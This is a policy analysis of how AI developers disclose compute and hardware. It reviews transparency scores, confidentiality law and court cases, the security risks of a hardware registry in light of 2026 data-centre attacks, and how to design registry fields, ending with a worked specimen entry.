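The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives the best overall picture of what companies disclose. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers searched public documents for the other six with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could contest their scores.

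Nine of the indicators cover compute:

- the compute used for the final training run
- the compute used including research and experiments
- how long the final run took
- the type and amount of hardware
- the compute provider
- energy use
- carbon emissions
- water use
- how the company divides compute among its teams

| Company and model | Compute points out of 9 |
|---|---|
| IBM (Granite 3.3), Writer (Palmyra X5) | 9 |
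| DeepSeek (R1) | 4 |
| AI21 Labs (Jamba 1.6), Meta (Llama 4) | 2 |
| Alibaba (Qwen 3), Amazon (Nova Premier), Google (Gemini 2.5), xAI (Grok 3) | 1 |
| Anthropic (Claude 4), Midjourney (V7), Mistral (Medium 3), OpenAI (o3) | 0 |

The average was 26%, but IBM and Writer account for most of it. The other 11 companies together earned 12 of a possible 99 points. Nine of those 12 points were for naming the compute provider or came from companies that disclosed little else, and Google and Amazon are their own providers. Wan and colleagues also found that the developers of the models thought to have used the most compute disclosed the least.

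Some of the scoring rules affect how to read these numbers. A developer can earn a point without giving a figure if it says it doesn't have the information and names the company that does. Explaining that a contract forbids disclosure usually earns the point too. Meta reported chip-hours but did not earn the point for total training compute.

The average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but companies' behaviour changed less than that drop suggests, because 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers made others stricter. Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its compute (6 × 10²³ FLOP) and energy use in 2024, but gave neither for its 2025 model.

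Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may treat compute as a competitive advantage because they invest so much in it. They also argue that the wide range of scores shows that disclosure depends heavily on each company's choice. That is partly true, but the perfect scores of IBM and Writer are weak evidence that OpenAI could disclose as much with as little harm to its business. IBM and Writer build fairly small models for business customers, who may reward openness, and they have no frontier training run to hide.

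Reports from 2026 show little improvement. Ríos and colleagues examined the roughly 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found no sign of the training chips for more than 40% of them. The real share may well be higher, because they counted a mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, as strong evidence of training on Nvidia chips. A developer may mention CUDA only because users will run the model on Nvidia chips. They also identified only the maker of the chips, not how many the developer used.

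Public reports link both OpenAI and Anthropic to Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips. But Ríos and colleagues write that, as of June 2026, neither company had disclosed which chips trained which model or how it divided the work between suppliers. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 discloses slightly more. It names the TPU v5p and describes training across several groups of 8,960 chips in more than one data centre, but doesn't give the number of groups or the training hours.

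The companies have volunteered a few facts since then, such as Anthropic's statement about its models' training compute and OpenAI's loss figures. Both companies were taking part in a public debate about how to limit the pace of AI development. They seem willing to release a sensitive number when it supports their argument. Such releases are a poor substitute for the same facts from every company on the same date.

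### How much is already public

A common reply to companies' worries is that outsiders already know most of this. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft report their capital spending every quarter, and suppliers often announce large sales. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's TPUs, and OpenAI agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD chips over several years. Outside groups such as Epoch AI draw on these statements for their estimates.

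The reply is convincing for some companies but not for others. Epoch AI's estimate of SpaceXAI's compute at the end of 2025 had a narrow margin of error, so a rival would have learned very little from an exact figure. A rival would have learned much more from Google DeepMind's exact figure, because the estimate ranged from one million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

Public sources also leave out the most sensitive facts. A capital-spending total combines AI chips with buildings and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. "Up to a million" chips is a ceiling, and the company may take fewer or receive them late. None of these sources reliably shows which chips trained which model, how heavily they are used this month, what the company pays per hour or how well its engineers use them. So a developer has a weak case for withholding its compute provider or last year's total capacity from a regulator,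 and a much better one for withholding its current spare capacity.

A government needs more than public estimates to enforce a limit, because they may be wrong by a factor of two. But where the public estimate is already good, a company loses little by disclosing the exact number.

### How the law protects a confidential report

In the United States, anyone can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 of the act lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information it got from outside the government. For decades, if a company had been required to submit the information, courts generally let the agency withhold it only with proof that releasing it would cause the company substantial competitive harm.

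The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, had asked how much each shop in the country collected in food stamps. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is always necessary.

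Hardware facts fit this test well. A developer that has never disclosed its chip count could easily show that it keeps the number private, and the industry's poor disclosure record would help it show that such secrecy is customary. The developer could not protect the name of a cloud provider it had announced in a press release. A registry law should expressly promise confidentiality, so that nobody has to argue about the question the Court left open.

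The exemption still leaves some uncertainty because, since 2016, an agency can withhold a record only if it also foresees harm to an interest the exemption protects, and courts have read that condition in different ways. Congress can avoid most of this dispute by exempting hardware entries from release in the registry law, because a separate exemption covers records that another statute specifically protects. The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for a federal official to disclose a company's confidential information without legal authority.

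The Defense Production Act gave additional protection to reports under President Biden's 2023 order. When a company asks for confidential treatment, the government may not publish its information unless the president determines that secrecy would be contrary to the interest of national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The rule would not automatically cover a registry created by a new statute, so Congress would have to copy it into that statute.

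Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the law to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. They may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, must secure it against cyberattacks, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion protects companies, but a registry becomes more useful as it builds up several years of figures. A drafter who wants to track trends should explicitly state that as a purpose of collecting the data.

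Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, a developer could redact its own published reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, among other reasons. It would have to describe the kind of information it removed, justify the removal, keep the full text for at least five years, and send an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary. California's SB 53 also requires a justification and five years' storage, but it does not require the developer to send the state the full text.

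This would be a sensible model for hardware fields, since the public would know that a figure exists and the regulator could check whether the reason for hiding it was honest. But the July text lets only officials who need to know see incident and risk reports, and does not extend that rule to the unredacted copies. Its section on compliance audits also requires the developer to send the Under Secretary a redacted report, which seems to conflict with the general rule about full copies.

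### xAI and California's training-data law

Companies can also argue that a disclosure law is unconstitutional. The leading AI case concerns data rather than hardware. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, covering at least 12 topics such as the data's sources, size and time period. xAI sued three days before the law took effect. In its complaint, xAI called the datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public," according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

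xAI argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak, and is too vague. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law during the case. As PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains, xAI had described how datasets in general can be valuable but had not shown that its own were unusual in their content, size or cleaning. It didn't help that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without suing, as Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) notes.

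The claim about forced speech came closer to succeeding. Judge Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on it, but he could suspend the law only if a win was likely. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI products, and American courts review rules about commercial speech less strictly than rules about other speech.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The judges seemed sceptical of its case at a hearing on 18 November, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports.

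xAI's trade-secret claim would be easier to make for hardware. A developer could point to one exact number, show that few people inside the company know it, and explain what a rival would do with it. But AB 2013 forces companies to tell the public, whereas a confidential registry would keep the number secret. The company would have to argue that merely telling the government destroys the secret's value, and that is much harder.

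A closer precedent for a registry is the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon requires drug makers that raise certain prices to report their costs, revenue and profit to a state agency. The agency publishes the reports but must leave out trade secrets unless the public interest requires their release. By the end of 2023 companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets, according to their trade association, PhRMA, and the agency had not published one. The court upheld the reporting duty and the public-interest exception. PhRMA (2026) petitioned the Supreme Court to overturn the decision.

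According to Part of the Appeal's *What you don't know can hurt you*, under *Stolfi* courts apply their strictest review to a duty to report to the government only if it forces a company to make a political or ideological statement. Reporting a chip count does not do that. But the reports in *Stolfi* concerned particular drugs that were already on sale. A developer could argue that its total capacity, or a cluster training an unreleased model, is further removed from any sale.

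The same court gave a partial answer on 9 November 2026, in a case about California's climate laws. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) describes a 2–1 decision that lets the state require large companies to publish their direct emissions and those from the energy they buy. The state probably can't require them to publish their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or their own predictions about climate risk.

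If courts treated hardware the same way, a law could probably require a developer to publish the chips and electricity it uses itself. The developer could more easily challenge a duty to publish what its customers run or what it plans for the next two years. The decision concerned public disclosure, so a developer would have a weaker case against giving those plans to a regulator in confidence. One of the judges would have blocked the emissions rules as well, reasoning that company-wide figures don't become commercial speech just because investors find them useful.

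A state that wanted public hardware disclosure would also need to explain how disclosure helps customers. It has a decent argument for disclosing the chips that run a model. Ríos and colleagues cite research in which accuracy varied by up to 9%, partly because of the inference hardware. It is harder to see how a customer would use the size of the training cluster.

A registry law should make clear from the start which facts the government may publish, whatever courts decide about speech. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could owe a pesticide company compensation for revealing data it had promised to keep secret, but not for data the company submitted knowing the government might disclose it. In *Stolfi*, even the judge who would have struck down part of the reporting duty rejected the claim for compensation, because Oregon's trade-secret law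 had long included a public-interest exception.

### The EU's data-centre figures

The EU's energy-efficiency rules may keep too much secret. The 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of larger data centres to publish information such as their energy and water use, except where the law protects trade secrets or confidentiality. But the Commission's 2024 regulation treats every figure for an individual data centre as confidential, so the European database shows the public only totals.

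The dispute is over whether the Commission could turn a limited exception into a blanket rule. Environmental law strengthens the case against secrecy. Under the Aarhus Convention, an international agreement on access to environmental information, and the EU laws that apply it, commercial confidentiality generally doesn't justify withholding information about emissions. Operators can answer that electricity use isn't itself an emission, since most of the pollution comes from power stations elsewhere, and that a rival could use a site's power figure to estimate its computing capacity.

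That last argument is true but not very strong for the largest sites, because Epoch AI already estimates their power fairly well from images and permits that anyone can obtain. The blanket rule makes more sense for smaller data centres that nobody has studied, or for figures such as how busy a site is. Requiring operators to justify secrecy field by field, as the FRONTIER Act would for redactions, would fit the directive better.

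The environmental argument would not apply to chip types, chip counts or the name of a developer's provider, because none of these is information about emissions. A drafter can therefore keep those fields confidential with less legal risk than keeping energy use confidential. But the fields are related, as Llama 4's emissions figure shows, so publishing each model's energy use would also reveal its approximate chip-hours.

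Publishing only totals also protects frontier AI developers less than ordinary data centre operators, because there are so few frontier developers. Suppose a country has two and publishes their combined capacity as 500,000 H100-equivalents. The one that owns 300,000 can subtract its own figure and learn that its rival has 200,000. With three developers, each can work out only the sum of the other two, but if one of those is tiny, that sum is close to the larger one's capacity. Statistical agencies therefore withhold any total that covers too few companies or that one company dominates, and a registry would need the same rule.

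## What an attacker could learn

Anyone can already download a map of the largest AI data centres, so an attacker who stole their addresses from a registry would gain very little. Details of which building holds which model and how the owner protects it are much harder to find and much more useful to an attacker. Governments have a poor record of protecting sensitive databases, so a drafter should plan for a leak. In January 2024, for example, intruders got into the US government's system for chemical-plant security plans, six months after the law behind it had lapsed.

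### The case for asking less

McKernon and colleagues advised against detailed hardware reporting partly because of the risk from saboteurs, spies and thieves. They worry, for example, that an inventory of a site's hardware could make it easier to copy a model's weights out of that data centre. A registry would hold these facts about every company in one place, so a single breach could expose them all. McKernon and colleagues also consider the names of people with access to a model hazardous, since those people could become targets.

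The risk from a registry depends on what an attacker could learn from it that they couldn't learn elsewhere. A stolen list of bank addresses wouldn't help a burglar, because the addresses are already public, but a list of the branches with the most cash and the oldest locks would.

By that test, the worry about chip counts looks overstated. Developers and chip makers announce many large purchases, and a thief who learns that a site has 50,000 H100s is not much closer to getting in. An intruder would gain more from details of the network, the management software and the security equipment. Most registry proposals don't include these, although the warning system O'Brien and colleagues propose would collect information on how the chips are networked.

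In their 2024 proposal, McKernon and colleagues would have developers describe the cybersecurity measures that protect their model weights, training data and source code. That description would surely be more useful to a thief than an inventory of chips. McKernon and colleagues also recommend a standard framework for judging security, such as the levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A registry could record only the level, which would reveal much less, though a stolen list of levels would still show which company had the weakest security.

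### What anyone can already see

Epoch AI uses satellite images to find and measure large data centres, and cooling equipment is one of the best clues. According to TechSpot, AI chips give off so much heat that this equipment usually stands around the building or on its roof, where satellites can photograph it. At Colossus 2, the researchers could see finished battery facilities and the gas turbines that the owner had installed across the state border in Mississippi. The chip count came from Elon Musk's public statement that 110,000 were running.

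Anyone can download the results for free as a spreadsheet, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A news story reposted on Poliverso says the database started with 13 of the largest American sites and in November 2025 covered about 15% of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide. By December 2026 Epoch AI put its coverage at 46%. Chinese sites are visible too, and in November 2026 Epoch AI added a report on Huawei's Horinger data centre to its *AI data centers* page.

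These estimates are easily good enough for choosing a target. Epoch AI's power figures are usually within a factor of 1.4, so a site that it puts at 1,000 megawatts probably has between

1,000 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 710 and 1,000 × 1.4 = 1,400 megawatts.

A saboteur needs to know only that the site is enormous.

Experts disagree about the order in which data centers reach one gigawatt. Data Center Richness noted that Epoch AI's data put Amazon's New Carlisle site first, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images, but it sells its model to companies instead of publishing it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A hostile government with its own satellites and spies can presumably do at least as well as either.

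Smaller sites are harder to identify from public sources. About half of the world's AI computing power is outside Epoch AI's database, and some local authorities don't publish construction records. In May 2026 the database had 38 data centres, and five of them lacked precise coordinates. A developer may also rent a few halls in a building that looks from above like any other warehouse. An attacker could learn something new about a site like that from a registry entry with the address and the tenant's name.

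### What stays hidden

Satellite images cannot show where a model's weights are stored, which is probably the most useful location for a thief to know. Every site that serves a model to users needs at least one full copy of the weights, so a thief with a list of those sites could pick the one with the weakest protection. Developers announce some information about these sites themselves when they sell a model through a cloud company, but they rarely name the building.

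A saboteur would instead look for a site that the company cannot do without. Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026) reports that Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, had practised for losing one of its six data centres, but not for losing three in four days. A registry that recorded each site's capacity and spare capacity would show an attacker how much a company had in reserve, while a single total for the whole company would not.

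The ratings in this table are rough judgements about a leaked entry, not about a confidential entry that stays confidential.

| Field | What outsiders can already find | What a leak would add | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address of a very large site | Public maps, images and permits | Confirmation | Low |
| Address of a small or rented site | Scattered records, often without the tenant | Place and tenant together | Moderate |
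| Company's total capacity | Estimates that may be wrong by a factor of two | An exact figure | Low |
| Chip types and numbers | Announcements and estimates | An exact inventory | Low |
| Capacity and spare capacity by site | Estimates of capacity only | Which sites the company cannot replace | High |
| Sites that hold a particular model | A few announcements | Where a thief could find the weights | High |
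| Network layout and security equipment | Very little | Help in getting past the defences | High |
| Description of security measures | General policies | Weak points | High |
| Security level on a standard scale | Some company statements | Which company is weakest | Moderate |
| Names of people with access | Staff pages and social networks | Whom to bribe or threaten | High |
| Planned sites | Permits and press releases | Firmer dates and sizes | Low to moderate |

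Some facts are more dangerous together than separately. The address of a famous campus is fairly harmless, and so is the name of a model, but a thief could use an entry that links them to learn where the model is kept. Registries tend to link facts because the links make them useful to officials.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Physical attacks on data centres are nearly unique to 2026. Egypt Independent calls them unique to that year, but a Russian missile destroyed a backup government data centre in Kyiv in February 2022, according to *Скорбная Data* from the Russian outlet RTVI. Governments carried out the 2026 attacks as acts of war and seem to have had little trouble finding their targets.

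On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. In September, AWS said it could not restore data held only at two of the sites, though most customers had recovered using backups or copies elsewhere, Mint's *Decoded* reports. Iran later attacked an Amazon site in Bahrain with missiles, and the United States struck a data centre in Iran.

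It would have been hard to keep the sites' locations secret, and probably too late. On 11 March Iran's Tasnim news agency published a list of dozens of technology sites in the region that it considered suitable targets, including data centres owned by Microsoft and Google. Iran said it attacked the Bahrain site because such centres support its enemies' military and intelligence work, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. It is still unclear whether the Amazon sites were used for any military work. Hiding a site's purpose may therefore not protect it either, if the attacker is willing to guess.

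A data centre's use does matter to an attacker who wants to stay within the law. Kubo Mačák, an expert on the laws of war, says that a data centre is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military operations and destroying it brings a concrete military advantage. Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă* relays this from Politico. A leaked registry entry that named a military customer could therefore help justify a strike. This is a good reason to leave the names of a site's other customers out of a model registry, which doesn't need them.

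In September Russia began a series of strikes on data centres in Kyiv. RTVI lists hits on several commercial operators, including Parkovyi, which occupies part of a convention centre. RTVI says Parkovyi is known as the country's largest data centre. Companies that sell server space have to tell customers where the servers will be, so these operators could hardly have kept their locations secret.

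Ukraine retaliated between 8 and 18 October with drone strikes on three Yandex data centres, a Sberbank data centre under construction, and one that serves the social network VKontakte. Interfax-Ukraine's *Fire Point* reports that after the attack on Yandex's site in Kaluga, the drone's maker named the industrial park and gave the site's design capacity as 63 megawatts. Yandex has only a handful of large data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services*, so they cannot have been hard to find.

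Fortune reports that the data centre in Sasovo, which Ukraine hit first, housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers, and Mint reports that the three sites together housed all three. If Ukraine chose the sites for their supercomputers, it needed to know which machines were where, and a registry could leak that kind of information. But Ukraine may have picked them because they were Yandex's biggest sites.

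Most experts expect the damage to take months or years to repair, and The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that Russia's AI industry was already short of chips and electricity. Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* reports that the hosting company MiroHost lost its Kyiv data centre on 23 September, but only about one customer in 20 was affected because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. On this evidence, spare capacity abroad protects a service much better than a secret address does.

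In the United States, the trouble has instead been threats against local officials and arrests at public meetings, which Gliha and Freeman (2026) describe in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*. In leaked assessments, police and intelligence agencies warn that extremists, criminals or foreign states may attack American data centres. Civil-rights lawyers reply that such reports often treat strong opinions as a sign of coming violence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’*. Either way, residents who have argued about a site at a planning hearing already know its address.

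### How well governments keep secrets

A drafter should assume that somebody will eventually break into the registry. If the chance of a serious breach is 3% a year, which is only an assumption, the chance of at least one in 15 years is

1 − 0.97¹⁵ ≈ 37%.

The practical question is which stolen fields would still do harm.

The usual cautionary example is the 2015 breach at the US Office of Personnel Management, which McKernon and colleagues attribute to hackers based in China. The stolen records included background checks and millions of fingerprints, which stay useful to a spy service for decades. Most hardware facts go out of date much sooner, but a data centre's address and general layout do not.

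McKernon and colleagues also cite a nun and two fellow pacifists who got into a US site that held 100 tons of enriched uranium. The example is weaker than it looks, because the intruders got past the fences and guards without breaching any records, and the site's location was already public. If anything, it suggests that money is better spent on guards than on keeping locations secret.

The closest precedent for a breached hardware registry is the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system that American companies with dangerous chemicals used to tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) what they stored and how they protected it. CISA says that an intruder had access from 23 to 26 January 2024 through a remote-access product made by Ivanti. Four days before the intrusion began, CISA had ordered other agencies to deal with flaws in that product.

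The intruder may have seen lists of chemicals, assessments of weak points, site security plans and personal details that companies had submitted for staff vetting. CISA had encrypted the files and found no evidence that anyone had copied the data, but it still had to warn companies that outsiders might have read their security plans. Federal law gave this information its own category of confidentiality, with penalties for officials who disclosed it, but those rules could not protect it from a flaw in a remote-access product.

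Congress had let the programme's legal authority lapse in July 2023, so CISA could no longer inspect the plants or enforce the plans, but it still had the files. For six months the companies had run the risk of a breach while the public got almost none of the benefit. A registry law with an expiry date should therefore include a rule for what happens to sensitive fields if Congress fails to renew it. The simplest rule is to delete them after a short grace period.

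The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) offers a better example to follow. It publishes the location of every commercial power reactor and a daily report of each one's power output, but it treats detailed security plans as "safeguards information". People who want to see this material generally need a work-related reason and a criminal-records check by the FBI. They must lock up documents they are not using, and may process the information only on computers cut off from any network that unauthorised people can reach.

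An internal investigation made public in 2014 found that hackers had broken into staff computers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission three times in about three years, twice from abroad. Such attacks are a good reason to keep the most sensitive files off the ordinary network, out of reach of a successful phishing email.

Nuclear-style handling would cost little for AI hardware because there would be so little information to protect. The personnel breach affected about 22 million people, and the chemical programme covered thousands of plants, but the Commerce Department expected no more than 15 companies to report under its 2024 rule. If each had ten important sites, the list would have at most 150 entries and could be printed on a few sheets of paper and kept in a safe.

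### Protecting sites the government knows about

Hiding a site from the government also makes it less secure, because officials can't defend a site they don't know about. According to Stokel-Walker, most industry standards focus on keeping intruders out of the building and offer little protection against drones. Operators can put screens around generators and ventilation equipment and install sensors that detect approaching aircraft. But aviation law generally forbids them to jam or shoot down a drone without official permission, so they need the government for that.

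Germany classes data centres as critical infrastructure and gives them special protection, DW reports. Ukraine decided on 25 September to strengthen the protection of its data centres, two days after an attack destroyed MiroHost's site, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow*.

India already classes data centres with sensitive work as critical infrastructure, but Jain (2026) notes in *Data Centres Become Prime Targets As Drone Warfare Transforms Modern Battlefield* that the label alone cannot protect a building from a long-range weapon. Russia had air defences near the Yandex sites, but they failed for reasons that are still unclear. An analyst quoted in Fortune says Russia has too little air defence for so large a country.

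The best argument for telling the government more is that it has limited capacity to defend data centres. Countries rank them below oil refineries and desalination plants when deciding what to defend, according to The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare*. A government that can protect only five of 50 sites needs to know which five matter most. It can find all 50 from permits and power connections, without a registry, but only the companies can say which sites hold the weights of their best models or would be hardest to replace.

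An attacker would want the same short list. The defence argument therefore supports giving it to the few officials who plan the protection of important sites, and doesn't require storing it with the other hardware fields. If the government doesn't plan to guard the sites, warn their owners of threats or help them improve their security, collecting the list only creates another copy that an attacker could steal.

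### National totals and competition between states

A government could also publish its country's total computing capacity without naming any site. This would help a saboteur very little, but a rival government might respond by building faster. McKernon and colleagues warn that shared data could intensify the race between developers, citing *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

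In that model, each team can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions, and the risk of disaster rises as teams learn more about one another's abilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners. That reason is weaker when the team can't see its rivals, because it might already be well ahead or hopelessly behind. The model is very simple, though, and a country's stock of chips is only a rough guide to how far along its developers are.

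But governments without figures on a rival tend to imagine the worst. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that it had only a handful. The discovery calmed the alarm, but the United States still deployed about 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Accurate numbers can remove a false reason to race while leaving other reasons in place.

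Much of the effect has already happened for AI hardware, because Epoch AI's estimates are public. Its report on the Horinger site discusses what that data centre shows about China's "compute gap". An official American total would mainly replace an estimate with a firmer number. A total below the public estimates might ease Beijing's concerns slightly, while a higher one would add to them.

Publishing planned capacity is more provocative than publishing current capacity. If a government reads that a rival plans to triple its computing power in two years, it has time to respond, even though the plan may never be carried out. If a country publishes a total at all, last year's installed capacity is safer.

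A rival also has little reason to believe a government's published computing total if it has no inspections to check it against. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia gave each other detailed data on their nuclear forces and allowed inspections, while the American government published only totals for each side. Until Russia suspended its participation in 2023, each country could check the other's numbers, which is why the published totals could reassure anyone.

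## Writing the registry entry

A drafter can specify each hardware field by making the same six decisions, starting with what an official would do with the answer. For most fields, the regulator gets an exact figure, the public gets a range or nothing, and the developer keeps the detailed records until an inspector asks for them. The drafter also has to check the fields together, because two fairly harmless figures can reveal a third.

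### Six decisions for each field

1. Name the decision that the field serves.
2. Choose the least precise value that still serves it.
3. Choose who reports it.
4. Decide who may see it.
5. Decide when the reporter must update it.
6. Set the penalty for getting it wrong.

The best way to keep the form short is to name the decision that each item would inform. McKernon and colleagues would exclude any information that a drafter can't clearly link to the registry's goals. A goal like "monitoring the industry" is too vague, because almost anything would pass. A better test is whether the drafter can complete the sentence "if the figure is above X, the agency will do Y". Total capacity passes, since an agency might send more evaluators to a company whose capacity had doubled. The EU applies a similar test later, when officials request an item from a developer. Under the European Commission's *Model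 Documentation Form*, they must state the legal basis and purpose of the request.

How precise a registry entry needs to be depends on the decision it will inform. A yes or no is enough to show whether a model is above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a range is enough to choose which models to test first. Officials who want to compare a figure with a provider's invoices need the exact number.

Few laws require reports from both the developer and its compute provider. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the New York and California laws place duties only on developers, while California's failed SB 1047 would also have covered compute providers and auditors.

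Secrecy clauses in contracts may stop providers and landlords from reporting. A draft federal bill on large data centres would void such clauses where they block a required disclosure, according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding. A registry law could copy this rule but limit it to disclosures to the regulator.

Penalties need the most care for training compute, because two correct methods can give totals 15 to 20% apart. The July FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, excuses false statements in a developer's public model reports if they were reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for the registration statement. If a drafter added training compute to that statement, an honest miscalculation could cost a developer $10,000 a day.

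The same fine is too small for deliberate falsehoods. McKernon and colleagues suggest fining companies a percentage of annual turnover, citing EU privacy law, which allows up to 4%, or $400 million for a company with $10 billion in turnover. Their main sanction is to forbid customers from using unregistered models. That suits a missing entry but would be far too harsh for a chip count that is 3% too low.

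King & Spalding reports that the data-centre bill sets fines according to fault, with up to $50,000 a day for negligence and $100,000 for knowing violations. A registry could do the same, with no fine for an honest error that the developer finds and corrects itself.

### Ways to disclose less

A range replaces an exact figure with a band, such as 10²⁰ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Some band edges should match legal thresholds, so that readers can still see which duties apply. Ranges make enforcement harder because they hide changes within the band. With chips of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, this band covers 50,000 to 150,000 chips, so a developer could triple its hardware without changing its entry. Ranges are therefore adequate for the public but not for a regulator that has to check the figures.

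Delay also makes sense mainly for publication. The largest sites grow 3.3-fold a year, so a year-old capacity figure is only about 30% of the current one and too old for most enforcement. The regulator should therefore get the current figure while the public gets the old one. The FRONTIER Act similarly lets a developer postpone publishing its report on a model it supplies in confidence for security reasons, as long as it sends the report to the Under Secretary by the time it supplies the model.

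Giving a region instead of an address hides a data centre's location only if several sites in the region match its description. If a state has just one 200-megawatt data centre, naming the state identifies the building. A drafter could have the entry name a region only if the region has at least five sites of similar size, and otherwise name only the country. Officials who need the address then have to ask the company for it, which delays them in an emergency and warns the company that an inspector may be coming.

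Separate storage avoids that warning. The main database calls a site "Cluster 17", and only a second file shows where Cluster 17 is. At the 3% annual risk of a serious breach assumed earlier, each file has a 37% chance of a breach within 15 years, and the chance of losing both is about

0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 14%.

This holds only if the two risks are independent, so the second file should be offline. Separate storage slows down ordinary analysis, and somebody with access to the second file has to be on call at night.

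Some records can stay at the developer's site. The FRONTIER Act would let developers require auditors to read documents on the premises and limit the notes and copies they take. If inspectors report only whether a total is right, the agency can't compare two companies' records and has no copy to consult when a new question comes up. It also has to trust the developer not to alter the originals.

Developers may soon have auditors on site anyway. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. But a safety audit need not cover hardware, so a registry law would have to require the audit to include it.

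A cryptographic commitment can show whether a developer has altered a record. The developer combines the record with a long random number and runs both through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns any file into a short code:

code = hash(record, random number).

The developer files only the code. Nobody can practically recover the record from the code, but changing a single digit of the record would produce a different code. If officials later demand the record, the developer gives them the record and the random number, and the officials recompute the code and check it against the one filed.

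The random number is necessary because without it, a computer could try every chip count up to ten million in seconds and find the one that produced the code. The developer should also seal each field separately, so that officials can open one without seeing the others.

A commitment restricts enforcement more than any of the other tools. Until officials open it, they can't search the record, add it to a total or notice that something looks wrong. It also proves only that the figure hasn't changed since filing, so the figure may have been false from the start. A developer could claim to have lost the random number needed to open it, so the law should treat a commitment that nobody can open as a false report.

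The law should leave the choice of hash function to regulations, which are easier to change. Hashim and colleagues report that the National Security Agency has just urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards, after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### A specimen entry

Suppose an invented developer, Quillmere, rents 120,000 chips from an invented provider, Stonebrook. Each chip can perform 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit floating-point numbers, without sparsity. The cluster's capacity is

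120,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) = 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

Quillmere trains a model on all of the chips for 100 days at 35% utilisation. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the training compute is

(2.4 × 10²⁰) × (100 × 86,400) × 0.35 ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The run takes 120,000 × 2,400 = 288 million chip-hours. For simplicity, Quillmere has no other chips and begins serving customers only after the run ends.

| Field | Public | Regulator | Inspectors only |
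|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Model name and registration number | Same | Same |
| Training compute | 3 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP | 7.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with the counting method | Job records |
| Compute capacity | 10²⁰ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, published a year late | 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, 8-bit floating point, without sparsity | Calculation and data sheets |
| Chips | Not shown | 120,000, with maker and model | Serial numbers |
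| Chip-hours | Not shown | 288 million, reported by Stonebrook | Invoices |
| Length of the run | Not shown | Not requested | 100 days, with start and end dates |
| Utilisation | Not shown | Not requested | 35%, with measurements |
| Compute provider | Stonebrook | Stonebrook, with a 24-hour contact | Contract |
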